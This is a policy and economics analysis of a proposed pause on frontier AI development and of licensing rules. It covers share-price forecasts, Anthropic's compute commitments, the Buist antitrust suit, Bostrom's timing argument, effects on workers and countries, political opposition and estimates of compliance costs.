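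Cancelling construction benefits a company only if the construction would have been a poor investment. Suppose a pause stops a hyperscaler from building a $100 billion data centre. The company loses $30 billion if the income from the data centre would be worth $130 billion today, but saves $10 billion if rivals are all building too and the income would be worth only $90 billion. A company that stopped alone might lose customers to its rivals, but a pause would stop them too. The rise in hyperscaler shares therefore suggests that some investors thought these companies were building too much for fear of falling behind.

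R&D World cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend about $7.6 trillion on computing, data centres and power for AI between 2026 and 2031. If a pause cut that by a tenth, their suppliers would lose about $760 billion in revenue. The suppliers' profits would fall by less, and much of that lost profit would go to the hyperscalers instead.

Dan Ives, another technology analyst, doubted that spending would fall. He expected Meta and other developers to use a slowdown at OpenAI and Anthropic to catch up, and noted that China wasn't slowing down. Luria doubted that a slowdown had begun, because the labs had not announced a moratorium and he thought either all of them would slow down or none would.

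### A forecast for a two-year pause

In May 2026, Peter McCluskey, who writes the investment blog Bayesian Investor, published a model of a much harsher pause. He wanted to protect his own investments and to predict how strong the opposition to a pause would be.

In his scenario, an international agency limits AI development for two years from the start of 2028. Spending on training falls by 90% at first, but computing power gets cheaper, so people use existing models more. AI improves at a fifth of the speed it otherwise would. Other high-performance computing slows by 15%, because regulators can't perfectly separate it from the research they want to stop. After the pause, progress resumes at half the unregulated rate.

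McCluskey forecasts AI revenue for each year to 2040, with and without the pause, and adjusts share prices for the change in expected growth and interest rates. He expects interest rates of about 7% in 2029 with the pause and 11% with no regulation, because AI firms would compete with other borrowers for capital during a boom. The lower rates under the pause soften the fall in share prices. He also assumes a brief panic, in which investors sell and lenders call in loans used to buy shares.

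| Sector | Value before the pause | Immediate change | Change after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductors | $8 trillion | −56.2% | −49.5% |
| Hyperscalers | $22 trillion | −34.1% | −23.8% |
| Frontier labs | $3 trillion | −68.9% | −63.9% |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | −43.6% | −34.1% |
| Rest of the S&P 500 | $35 trillion | −12.0% | −0.6% |
| Whole S&P 500 | $72 trillion | −27.8% | −17.6% |

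A pause on frontier development would immediately reduce the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, by about $20 trillion. Frontier labs would lose the largest share of their value but account for only a tenth of the total loss. Most of the loss would fall on people who own the whole index, often through a pension.

Small investors now own part of the labs directly too. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026) and set aside up to 20% of the shares for small investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026). Those shares were worth at most about $16 billion at the offer price, and small investors would lose $11 billion of that if McCluskey's figure for frontier labs applied.

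McCluskey also changed one assumption at a time to see how far the S&P 500 would fall immediately.

| Assumption | Mildest case | Central case | Harshest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much economic growth depends on AI | −22.5% | −27.8% | −31.8% |
| How much of AI's value needs new training runs | −22.2% | −27.8% | −31.2% |
| How strictly governments regulate AI after the pause | −24.5% | −27.8% | −30.3% |
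| How fast computing power would have grown | −24.1% | −27.8% | −30.8% |
| Length of the pause (one, two or four years) | −27.5% | −27.8% | −29.6% |
| How much easy progress remains | −27.1% | −27.8% | −28.4% |

The index falls by 18.9% when the first two assumptions are both at their mildest and by 35.9% when both are at their harshest. Changing one assumption at a time gives a loss for the hyperscalers of between 26.3% and 40.4%.

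#### Problems with the forecast

These ranges make the forecast look more certain than it is, because none of them directly varies the most important assumption. McCluskey assumes that without a pause, economic growth would rise to 30% a year by 2040, fast enough to double the economy in less than three years. AI revenue would grow from $350 billion in 2025 to about $200 trillion in 2040, more than the world produces today. He describes this growth path as what investors would expect in 2028, not as his own forecast, and their losses from a pause would be smaller if they expected less growth.

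Because the baseline forecast grows so fast, 88% of the lost revenue before discounting falls in the last five years of the forecast, and only 0.3% falls in the two years of the pause. That helps to explain why doubling the pause from two years to four makes so little difference. It also means that the model mostly estimates the cost of slower progress after the pause. The published results don't include a short pause followed by a return to full speed.

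McCluskey's model gives an "implied AI sector market cap loss" of $839.51 trillion, which can't be right, because the four AI sectors in the same model are worth only $37 trillion and shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. The figure is 7.5 times the model's estimate of the present value of lost revenue, about $112 trillion, so the model may have applied a valuation multiple to an amount that already included revenue from all future years. If a fifth of that lost revenue were profit, the loss would be about $22 trillion, which is at least possible. The model's percentages don't seem to depend on the $839.51 trillion total, since the losses in its sector table add up to about $16 trillion for AI companies.

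The results for the rest of the economy are more plausible. Companies outside AI lose 12% in the panic but recover almost completely within a year. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Yglesias points out that the resources now going into AI would otherwise be used elsewhere, so subtracting data-centre construction from economic growth, as many people do, overstates how much growth would fall without it. The argument is stronger for electricians than for specialised chip factories, which would take much longer to repurpose.

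#### Comparing the forecast with September

Nvidia's abnormal fall of 2.8% is consistent with McCluskey's forecast of a 56% loss for semiconductors if Amodei's essay made such a pause 5 percentage points more likely. But a 28% loss would produce the same fall if the essay made a pause 10 points more likely. The essay's effect on that probability is unknown, so the September prices neither support nor contradict the forecast for chip makers.

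McCluskey forecasts that hyperscalers would lose a third of their value, but three of the four in Roytburg's report rose on news that made a slowdown more likely. This may be partly because the two slowdowns are so different. A mild slowdown lets a hyperscaler save on construction while demand for existing models keeps growing. In McCluskey's scenario, regulation holds back AI for a decade or more, and the companies lose the growth that justified their share prices.

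The baselines differ as well. McCluskey assumes that share prices before the pause are not a bubble, so the data centres would have been good investments. His published results include lost revenue but not the money companies would save by not building data centres. Investors who expected poor returns from that construction would see the saving as the main effect. The panic McCluskey describes would also lower hyperscalers' share prices along with everything else, whereas one essay did not cause a comparable panic.

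Hyperscalers could therefore gain from a mild slowdown and lose from a severe one. An analyst who used only the September prices might wrongly expect them to support a pause as strict as McCluskey's.

### When the bills keep coming

Frontier developers have committed to some very large payments. Running out of cash to make them can bankrupt a company, while a fall in its share price does not.

In a filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in purchase and lease commitments, mostly for computing, up slightly from $895.4 billion in an earlier version. It owes $70.7 billion of this within a year of 30 September 2026 and expects the amount due to reach $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Some of the contracts may require payment even for capacity that Anthropic doesn't use, but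 its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026).

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $67 billion a year, slightly less than the commitments due in the first year. Revenue grew by about 45% in that quarter alone, and if it kept growing at anything like that rate, the company could easily pay. A pause could stop that growth while leaving the commitments in place.

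Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its share sale. The $81.3 billion from the sale brings the total to about $212 billion, assuming all of it went to the company. The table compares revenue and cash with the commitments through 2030. It leaves out new borrowing and all other costs, including staff.

| Revenue from October 2026 | Total revenue to end of 2030 | Commitments | Cash left at end of 2030 |
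|---|---|---|---|
| Double the third-quarter rate | $571 billion | $452 billion | $332 billion |
| Same as the third quarter | $286 billion | $452 billion | $46 billion |
| Half the third-quarter rate | $143 billion | $452 billion | −$97 billion |

If its revenue stayed flat, Anthropic could pay for its computing power until the end of 2030 but would have only about $11 billion a year for everything else. If revenue halved, it would run out of money around late 2029, or sooner if staff pay is included. A two-year pause that started after another year of rapid growth would be much easier to survive.

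A developer's revenue would depend heavily on who else had to pause. Anthropic could go on selling its existing models if every developer stopped, because customers would have no better model to switch to. If it stopped alone, rivals would overtake it while its bills stayed the same. According to Mowshowitz, the company's October filing makes clear that it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and warns that it will lose to competitors if it fails to automate its own research. Anthropic therefore has a strong financial reason to prefer a pause that binds everyone.

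Amodei has said that Anthropic plans its purchases around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay for them if demand falls short. That leaves some margin for a mild slowdown, but a pause as severe as McCluskey's could easily be worse than that scenario.

#### Who is left with the loss

Anthropic's suppliers would bear some of the loss, with the amount depending on their contracts. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes several of these contracts using other companies' filings. SpaceX rents computing power to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can cancel with 90 days' notice. In a pause, Anthropic could cancel and pay about $3.75 billion for the notice period, and SpaceX would have to find another customer. TeraWulf, a data-centre company, has a 20-year lease for about 401 megawatts in Kentucky,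 with no such clause mentioned. It is better protected if its tenant can still pay.

A separate company bought Google's chips with about $35 billion of debt and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, the chip designer, guarantees $29 billion of that debt. If Anthropic stopped paying and the chips were worthless, Broadcom would owe $29 billion and the lenders would lose the other $6 billion or so. The chips would probably still be worth something, though less than usual if a pause forced many companies to sell theirs at the same time.

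Anthropic's shareholders have accepted that the company may put safety ahead of profit. The company is a public benefit corporation, and Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) says that it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. Its directors could therefore defend a costly pause to shareholders more easily than most boards. But suppliers and lenders can still demand what they are owed under their contracts, whatever Anthropic's reason for pausing.

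## A pause on frontier development: users, workers, countries and the opposition

Most people own few or no AI shares, but a pause could still cost them money, and some of them could die as a result, according to one argument.

### Subscribers

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent every paying subscriber in the country. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down and that subscriptions will be worth less as a result, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*.

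That loss would be a forgone gain. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month, and next year's product would be worth $10 a month more to her under full-speed competition than under a slowdown. With a slowdown she loses $120 over the year, even if the product still improves. The plaintiffs are asking for triple damages, which would come to $360 for her and $7.2 billion for 20 million subscribers like her. But they would have to persuade a court of how much the unbuilt models would have been worth.

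The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, rests on section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. Instead, they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' public replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman replied two days later that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs present Amodei's remark as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's reply as proof of intent.

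They don't allege that the safety fears are fake. They accept that any company may slow down on its own, and that all of them may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their weakest point is probably the claim that the companies made an agreement. None of the public statements set a limit on training or a date for a release, so a court might decide that the executives were praising an idea rather than making a deal. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

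### People who are ill or old

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would itself cause deaths. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, since everyone alive today will eventually die and superintelligence might cure ageing and most diseases.

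In his simplest calculation, the average person lives 40 more years without superintelligence, or 1,400 with it if it doesn't kill everyone. The second figure is roughly how long people would live if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Building superintelligence increases a person's expected remaining life as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97% (1 − 40/1,400).

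This compares building superintelligence with never building it, whereas a pause only postpones it. Bostrom has more elaborate models for the timing, but a rough version shows who loses. Suppose that superintelligence built today would have a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that otherwise it would cure everyone at once. If m is a person's chance of dying in the coming year, a one-year delay improves that person's chance of reaching the cure only if

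(1 − m) × (1 − risk after the delay) > 1 − 20%

| Person | Chance of dying within a year (approximate, rich country) | Fall in risk needed to make the delay worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 20 | 0.1% | 0.08 percentage points |
| Aged 50 | 0.4% | 0.3 points |
| Aged 80 | 5% | 4.2 points |
| Aged 90 | 15% | 14.1 points |

Anyone with more than a 20% chance of dying within the year loses from the delay, no matter how safe it makes AI. A young person gains if safety research makes almost any progress during the delay. Amodei writes that an extra year or two could "greatly reduce the risk", in an essay quoted in TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*. If he is right, even many 80-year-olds would gain.

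The argument depends on several assumptions. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the acceptable risk in Bostrom's calculation would fall from 97% to 33%. New treatments also need clinical trials and factories, which superintelligence might speed up but probably could not make instant. Regulators could exempt medical AI from a pause, as the treaty by Scher and colleagues does for narrow uses.

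Bostrom also counts only people who are already alive. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he had pointed out that if future generations count equally, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The two papers are consistent because they address different moral questions. Someone who cares about her grandchildren's lives as well as her own would take a position between the two.

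Bostrom accepts some pauses. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop AI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, when researchers can study the actual system. He would therefore be more sceptical of a long halt starting now. He also warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

### What existing models could still do

Users and patients would lose less from a pause if they could still get much more from existing models. Anthropic's customers were paying about $67 billion a year for its models, and presumably thought they were worth at least that much. Many other organisations had barely begun to use such models. New technology often takes a long time to raise productivity. American factories did not get most of their productivity gains from electricity until about four decades after the first power stations opened, because they had to redesign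 their buildings and routines around electric motors.

Nobody has a good estimate of the remaining benefit yet. Researchers who measure how a model affects a hospital's work need months or years, and by the time they finish, the hospital is using a newer model. Developers hold the best data on what people do with their models and publish little of it. When a model fails at a task, it is also hard to tell whether the model is incapable of it or nobody has built the software it needs. A pause might increase investment in that software, since companies would no longer expect the next model to make it obsolete. It might also reduce that investment if investors lost interest in AI altogether.

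The forecaster also has to estimate the value of the models that the pause would prevent, which is even less certain. That estimate was among the guesses that changed McCluskey's forecast the most.

### Workers

A pause would help some workers by delaying the AI that would replace them. Suppose a translator earns $60,000 a year and would lose her job to a new model in 2028, then find another that pays $40,000. A two-year pause would let her earn an extra $20,000 a year for two years, or $40,000 before discounting. She would still lose the job in 2030 unless she had retrained or retired by then. A 63-year-old translator who planned to retire in 2030 would avoid the loss entirely, although Bostrom would count her among those with the most to lose from delays in medical progress.

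Workers who build data centres and chips would lose. Suppose again that a pause cut spending on AI infrastructure by $760 billion over six years. If a quarter of that would have gone to construction, a third of the construction spending would have gone to wages, and each worker would have cost $90,000 a year, the cut would eliminate about 117,000 jobs for six years. All of these assumptions are guesses, and some of the workers would find other jobs, as Yglesias's argument suggests.

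The builders are much more likely to fight a pause. They know it would affect them, and many belong to unions that already lobby for data centres. The translator may not know that a model due in 2028 would take her job, so she is unlikely to join a campaign to delay it. She belongs to what Olson calls a forgotten group, which in this case would gain from the restriction.

### Countries

The US government's main worry is China. In September, when asked about a slowdown, Trump told reporters that America was ahead "and, frankly, I want to keep it that way", according to TechRadar. If America led by six months and only American developers stopped, China could catch up within six months and would be ahead after a year. Faster copying or theft of American methods would help China catch up sooner, while its shortage of chips would slow it down. A pause that bound both countries would avoid the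 problem, but only if each could check that the other had stopped.

John Strand, a security firm owner and one of the experts TechRadar consulted, compared the situation to the nuclear arms race. He doubts that restrictions adopted by single companies or countries can hold unless the United States, China and the main developers negotiate together.

China's foreign ministry objected to the proposal, even though an American slowdown might seem to benefit China. It called the proposal fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook", and a spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that confrontation would disrupt global AI governance. What Amodei wrote helps explain the objection. He described a Chinese lead in AI as a grave danger to the world, and he wanted democracies to agree on rules before they approached authoritarian governments. Anthropic had also supported the quotas on chip exports. To Beijing, this could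 look like a plan to lock in America's lead and then ask China to accept it. China did not reject limits on AI as such, so it might respond differently to limits it helped design.

Most countries have no frontier developer, so they would lose no profits from frontier model sales during a pause. Their citizens would wait longer for better models, as Americans would. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would lose sales of chips and chipmaking machines, and Malaysia would lose data-centre business. Countries that export office work, such as India and the Philippines, have more reason to welcome a delay, because AI could replace much of that work. All of these countries would be exposed to a catastrophe that started in a data centre abroad, so they have a large stake in a decision that the United States and China might make without them.

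A long pause could also leave countries that start late permanently behind. If existing developers keep their best models and nobody may train a new one, those countries have to buy from the existing developers. Critics have made a similar complaint about the nuclear non-proliferation treaty since the 1960s, because it allowed five countries to keep their weapons.

### The employees' letter

Many of the people who asked for the means to slow AI would lose money if it slowed. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated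 AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

AI companies often pay employees partly in shares. An engineer with $3 million of shares in a frontier lab would lose about $2 million in a pause if McCluskey's forecast for frontier labs were right. But signing the letter did little to make that loss more likely. If the letter raised the chance of such a pause by 0.1 percentage points, it cost the engineer about $2,000 in expected wealth. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI didn't have to defy their employers to sign either, because both companies endorsed the letter. The signatures are therefore good evidence that fear of AI is common inside the labs, but weak evidence that the signatories would give up their fortunes over it. A resignation, such as Jacob Coxon's in September, is stronger evidence of that willingness because it costs at least a salary.

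The letter's signatories also described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The plaintiffs in the subscribers' lawsuit now cite the letter as an early sign of coordination.

### Reactions to Amodei's proposal

Huamani reports that three of Amodei's competitors, Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, publicly responded favourably to his September essay on the day he published it. Several Democratic leaders and candidates were also calling for sweeping regulation of AI.

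Trump rejected the proposal on social media and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy". Most Republicans sided with him. On 15 September, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, calls this the first public sign of the administration's view of the exemption, although Ferguson said he was speaking for himself. Republican senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to exempt such powerful companies.

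Some opponents of big technology companies were just as hostile. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse but still want a way for safety talks to go ahead.

#### Would a pause shut out rivals?

Ferguson's suspicion has a long history in economics. Firms sometimes ask for regulation because it hurts their competitors more than it hurts them, which is a form of regulatory capture. The Trump administration made this accusation in October, calling the exemption request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

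The economist Alex Tabarrok thinks this story doesn't fit, and there are good reasons to agree. A firm that wants to keep rivals out should ask for a rule that burdens newcomers and spares its own products. Limits on the pace of frontier AI bind the leaders first, while firms behind them can keep improving until they reach the same limit, as Dan Ives expected Meta to do. A strict pause would also hurt frontier labs more than almost anyone, because they have high valuations and large computing bills.

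Trump asked why the companies would want regulation that, if strong, would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". The question is fair but hard to reconcile with his administration's claim that the companies were protecting their profits.

A pause could still help incumbents, for example if existing models stayed on sale, as they would under the draft treaty, or if the rules required expensive audits.

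A cartel is a more plausible worry. OpenAI runs at a heavy loss, largely because it and its rivals have to keep up with one another. If they all agreed to improve their models a little more slowly, each could spend less on training without losing customers to the others. The subscribers allege this kind of harm, which can occur without keeping newcomers out. The companies' incentive is strongest for a mild slowdown, since a severe one would also stop the growth they need.

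None of this shows what the executives want, because a person can sincerely fear a catastrophe and also prefer to prevent it in a way that saves money. A better test would be whether the companies support rules that cost them more than they cost their rivals, and whether they keep supporting those rules when they affect the companies' own plans.

### The antitrust obstacle

Antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree to slow down, even for a good reason. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The association argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The Court held that a group of competitors can't defend such an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI developers who agreed to release better models more slowly could have the same defense rejected.

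Antitrust law leaves much more room for other kinds of safety work. Companies can usually share information about a security flaw or develop common tests without agreeing on how fast to improve their products. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes allow more cooperation than the dispute over a waiver suggests. Antitrust law also doesn't stop a government from ordering a slowdown.

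For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts whether agreements to slow AI for safety should get special treatment. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. One suggested that the agencies could answer requests for a "business review letter", in which the Justice Department says whether it intends to challenge a plan. Another warned of industries that had set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". The experts were hand-picked and the published answers are anonymous, so the answers are more useful for their arguments than as a measure of expert opinion.

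Justice Department guidance would protect the companies only partly, because the department's promise not to sue doesn't bind anyone else. Subscribers could still bring a case like *Buist*, although a judge might give the department's view some weight. Only Congress could reliably protect the companies from private lawsuits over an agreement on the pace of development.

The companies and their critics also described the request differently. Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but Law360 reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Permission to compare safety tests is much easier to defend than permission to decide together when to release a product.

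By early December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had announced no shared limit on training or on the speed of progress, and no exemption had passed. According to Stan, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September that the company had been working with the other two for several weeks. Anthropic had committed itself only to admitting outside evaluators.

### Which opposition mattered

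President Trump's opposition probably mattered most, because he could have removed several of the other obstacles by asking Congress for a law, telling his agencies to issue guidance, or opening talks with China. He instead treated the slowdown as a threat to America's lead. On 19 September he said he would form an AI task force and appoint an "AI czar", but gave few details. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so a bill might get further in 2027, but Trump could veto it.

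Antitrust law blocked the companies from agreeing among themselves to slow down, but it didn't block other ways of achieving a slowdown. An exemption from Congress would have let the companies negotiate a limit, but it would not have forced them to accept one or bound a rival that refused to join. Altman said OpenAI could start work without an exemption, and the subscribers sued only after the proposal had met strong political resistance. The lawsuit could matter more if the companies get close to an agreement.

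China's objection came too late to explain why American officials disliked the idea. Competition with China mattered more than anything Beijing said, because it gave Trump his main public reason for refusing. Even so, a Chinese offer to slow down under inspection would have made that reason harder to defend.

AI shares fell after the essay, but no shareholder group is known to have forced a company to drop the plan, and investors rushed to buy Anthropic's shares two months later. Investors' influence may be indirect, because a company that needs their money has to convince them that it will keep up with its rivals.

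The record also doesn't show that people who would lose from a pause persuaded Trump to oppose it. He already wanted faster AI development, and he may have reached the same decision without hearing from any chip maker or building union. Nobody with the power to impose a strict pause had asked for one, and even Amodei had not proposed one, so the people who would lose from it have had little to oppose so far.

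## Licensing: what compliance costs large and small developers

Unlike a pause, licensing would let developers keep building more capable models if they met certain conditions. The cost to them depends mainly on whether they have to wait for permission.

### What a developer has to do

The lighter kind of licensing is already law in two American states, neither of which makes developers wait for approval. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both cover developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety plan. Developers have 15 days to report a serious incident in California and 72 hours in New York, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). New York also has a registration programme. Fines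 can reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

Stricter proposals include the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July 2026 that would require independent audits and give larger developers heavier duties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A Senate draft goes further and would impose a duty of care on AI firms, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A proposed California ballot initiative would create a commission that would certify frontier companies every year and could sometimes delay a more capable system (California Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026).

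Light requirements can also become stricter over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a path on which developers first notify the government of large training runs, later need approval for them, and eventually must pass independent tests before release.

| Expense | Lighter duties | Approval in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | People to write safety plans and report incidents | The same, plus people to prepare applications and answer the regulator |
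| Evaluations | Often tests the developer already runs | Tests the regulator specifies, repeated if the model fails |
| Audits | Under some proposals | Outside testing of each model, perhaps inspections of data centres |
| Security | Usually a published description | Perhaps a fixed standard for protecting model weights |
| Insurance | Usually none | Perhaps a condition of the licence |
| Waiting | None | Weeks or months for each model |

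Security could be among the largest of these expenses. Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. A licence requiring that level would have forced every developer to spend more on security. The price of insurance would depend on the liability it covered. If a developer had a 0.1% chance each year of owing $1 billion, an insurer would have to charge at least $1 million a year to cover the expected loss.

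### Where the European figures come from

Most published estimates of compliance costs concern the EU's AI Act, and many of them are based on one 2021 study. That study covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that assesses students, not frontier models.

The European Commission ordered a study of compliance costs from CEPS, a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies. They imagined an AI system worth €170,000 and estimated that meeting five requirements, including human oversight and accuracy, would take 343 hours of work. At €32 an hour, that cost €10,977. Extra data, security testing and a fifth of an employee's time raised the total to €29,277 a year, or 17% of the system's value. Subtracting the cost of what firms would be doing anyway by 2025 reduced it to €18,629, or 11%.

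The European Commission's separate impact assessment gives lower figures. Its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) put the total compliance cost at €100 million to €500 million by 2025, or up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI. Proving compliance could add another 2–5%. A Commission table puts the cost for a single system at €6,000 to €7,000 for complying and €3,000 to €7,500 for proving it. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds the two percentages to get 6–10% and suggests that European prices may rise by as much, but that would happen only if developers passed on the whole cost.

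Critics published much higher estimates. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* presented a figure from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the proposal. The figure almost certainly came from the 2021 study, whose high-growth projections for 2021 to 2025 add up to €31.3 billion. But those projections assume that the rules cover every AI system in the EU and that nobody already meets them. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) objected that only about 10% of systems would be high-risk. Correcting both assumptions with the study's own figures reduces the total to about €2.4 billion. A few weeks before CEPS responded, Mueller had written in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) that the debate depends on what share of systems will count as high-risk.

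Mueller also put the cost for a small or mid-sized firm with a high-risk system at up to €400,000. CEPS thinks he added €330,000, its upper estimate for setting up a quality management system (a firm's procedures for checking its own work), to €71,400 for annual maintenance. An EU official told Tech Monitor that the figure came from an expert on medical devices and applied to companies with 100 employees. Both explanations describe a firm that starts from nothing, which is a worst case but more likely for a startup than for most firms. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) still repeats both the 17% and the €400,000.

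The figure of $35,000 a year is even further from its source. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, write that companies in the EU spend up to that much on compliance, but the 2021 study forecast the cost for a single AI system. They cite a paper on health care, *Balancing Innovation and Control* (Bignami, Russo and colleagues, 2025), which had converted the study's €29,277 into $34,153. At €29,277 per system, a company with ten high-risk medical systems would pay about €293,000 a year. Certification, which Bignami and colleagues list separately at €16,800 to €23,000 per system, would add at least €168,000.

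The choice of method can change a cost estimate more than tenfold. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, an EU website, describes an analysis that estimated costs for smaller firms at about €4 million when it scaled them to the value of the AI market, and at €301,200 under another method. Help from publicly funded testing centres lowered the second figure to €229,444.

### Estimates for frontier developers

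The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) is the main estimate of compliance costs for general-purpose models. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, it counts five extra staff for three months (€362,500), outside evaluators (€101,162), and documentation and quality management (€360,000). The total is about €824,000, or 1.34% of the investment in the model. At 10^26 FLOP, the cost rises to €1.4 million but falls to 0.07% of the investment.

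The Future Society wanted stricter rules, which gave it a reason to estimate low compliance costs. But it used high San Francisco salaries and a European Parliament draft that it considered the strictest available, both of which raise the estimate. The estimate leaves out security upgrades and delays. It also assumes that every developer spends €41 million a year on staff, which makes the percentages look small. A developer that built a model for €5 million in total would spend about 16% of that on compliance.

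Estimates for the American laws are much weaker. For *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several chatbots to read the RAISE Act and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would spend on compliance. They suggested 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 a year afterwards. At $100 an hour, the first year would cost $107,000 to $281,000. Rinehart takes the wide range as a sign that the law's cost is unpredictable, but it may only mean that chatbots are bad at estimating compliance work. The estimates also apply to an earlier version of the bill, which required regular outside audits.

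The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 counts costs to the state, such as enforcing whistleblower protections, but not costs to developers. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?* describes an official California estimate of $6,768 per business for risk assessments, based on 120 hours of work at $56.40 an hour. That estimate is for assessments under the state's consumer privacy law, not SB 53. The privacy law covers about 52,000 businesses, almost none of them frontier developers.

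The proposed California commission would cost the companies far more, because it could charge them up to 0.5% of their revenue in the state. A developer that earned $5 billion there would pay up to $25 million a year.

### Why size matters

Suppose lighter duties cost $1 million a year, close to The Future Society's estimate for one model, and approval in advance costs $5 million, as in the invented bill. The last column exempts anyone who spends less than $50 million a year on development.

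| Annual development budget | Lighter duties | Approval in advance | Approval, with exemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 20% | 100% | 0% |
| $100 million | 1% | 5% | 5% |
| $5 billion | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Without the exemption, approval would cost the smallest developer its whole budget. With it, the $100 million developer would pay the largest share of its budget, 50 times the share that the largest developer would pay. The exemption also gives a developer that spends $49 million a reason not to spend $51 million, because crossing the threshold would cost it $5 million a year. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out the related flaw that a threshold splits developers into two groups, while most risks vary continuously.

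A charge based on revenue, like the California commission's, is not proportionally heavier for small firms, because it takes the same share of revenue from every firm that pays it.

### What a three-month wait costs

Suppose each developer's new model would sell for a year and earn, after running costs, 20% more than its development budget. If a three-month approval only delays the start of that year, the developer loses about 2.4% of those earnings at a 10% discount rate. If a rival's next model would end sales on the same date regardless of the delay, the developer loses a quarter of those earnings.

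| Annual development budget | Loss if all sales come three months later | Loss if three months of sales disappear |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $0.14 million | $1.5 million |
| $100 million | $2.8 million | $30 million |
| $5 billion | $141 million | $1.5 billion |

For the largest developer, the delay costs far more than $5 million of paperwork, whether sales are lost or only postponed. For the $100 million developer, the delay costs more than the paperwork only if the sales are lost. In general, a delay that loses sales costs more than the paperwork if the model would have earned more than about $1.7 million a month. If the delay only postpones the profit, that profit must total more than about $212 million for the delay to cost more.

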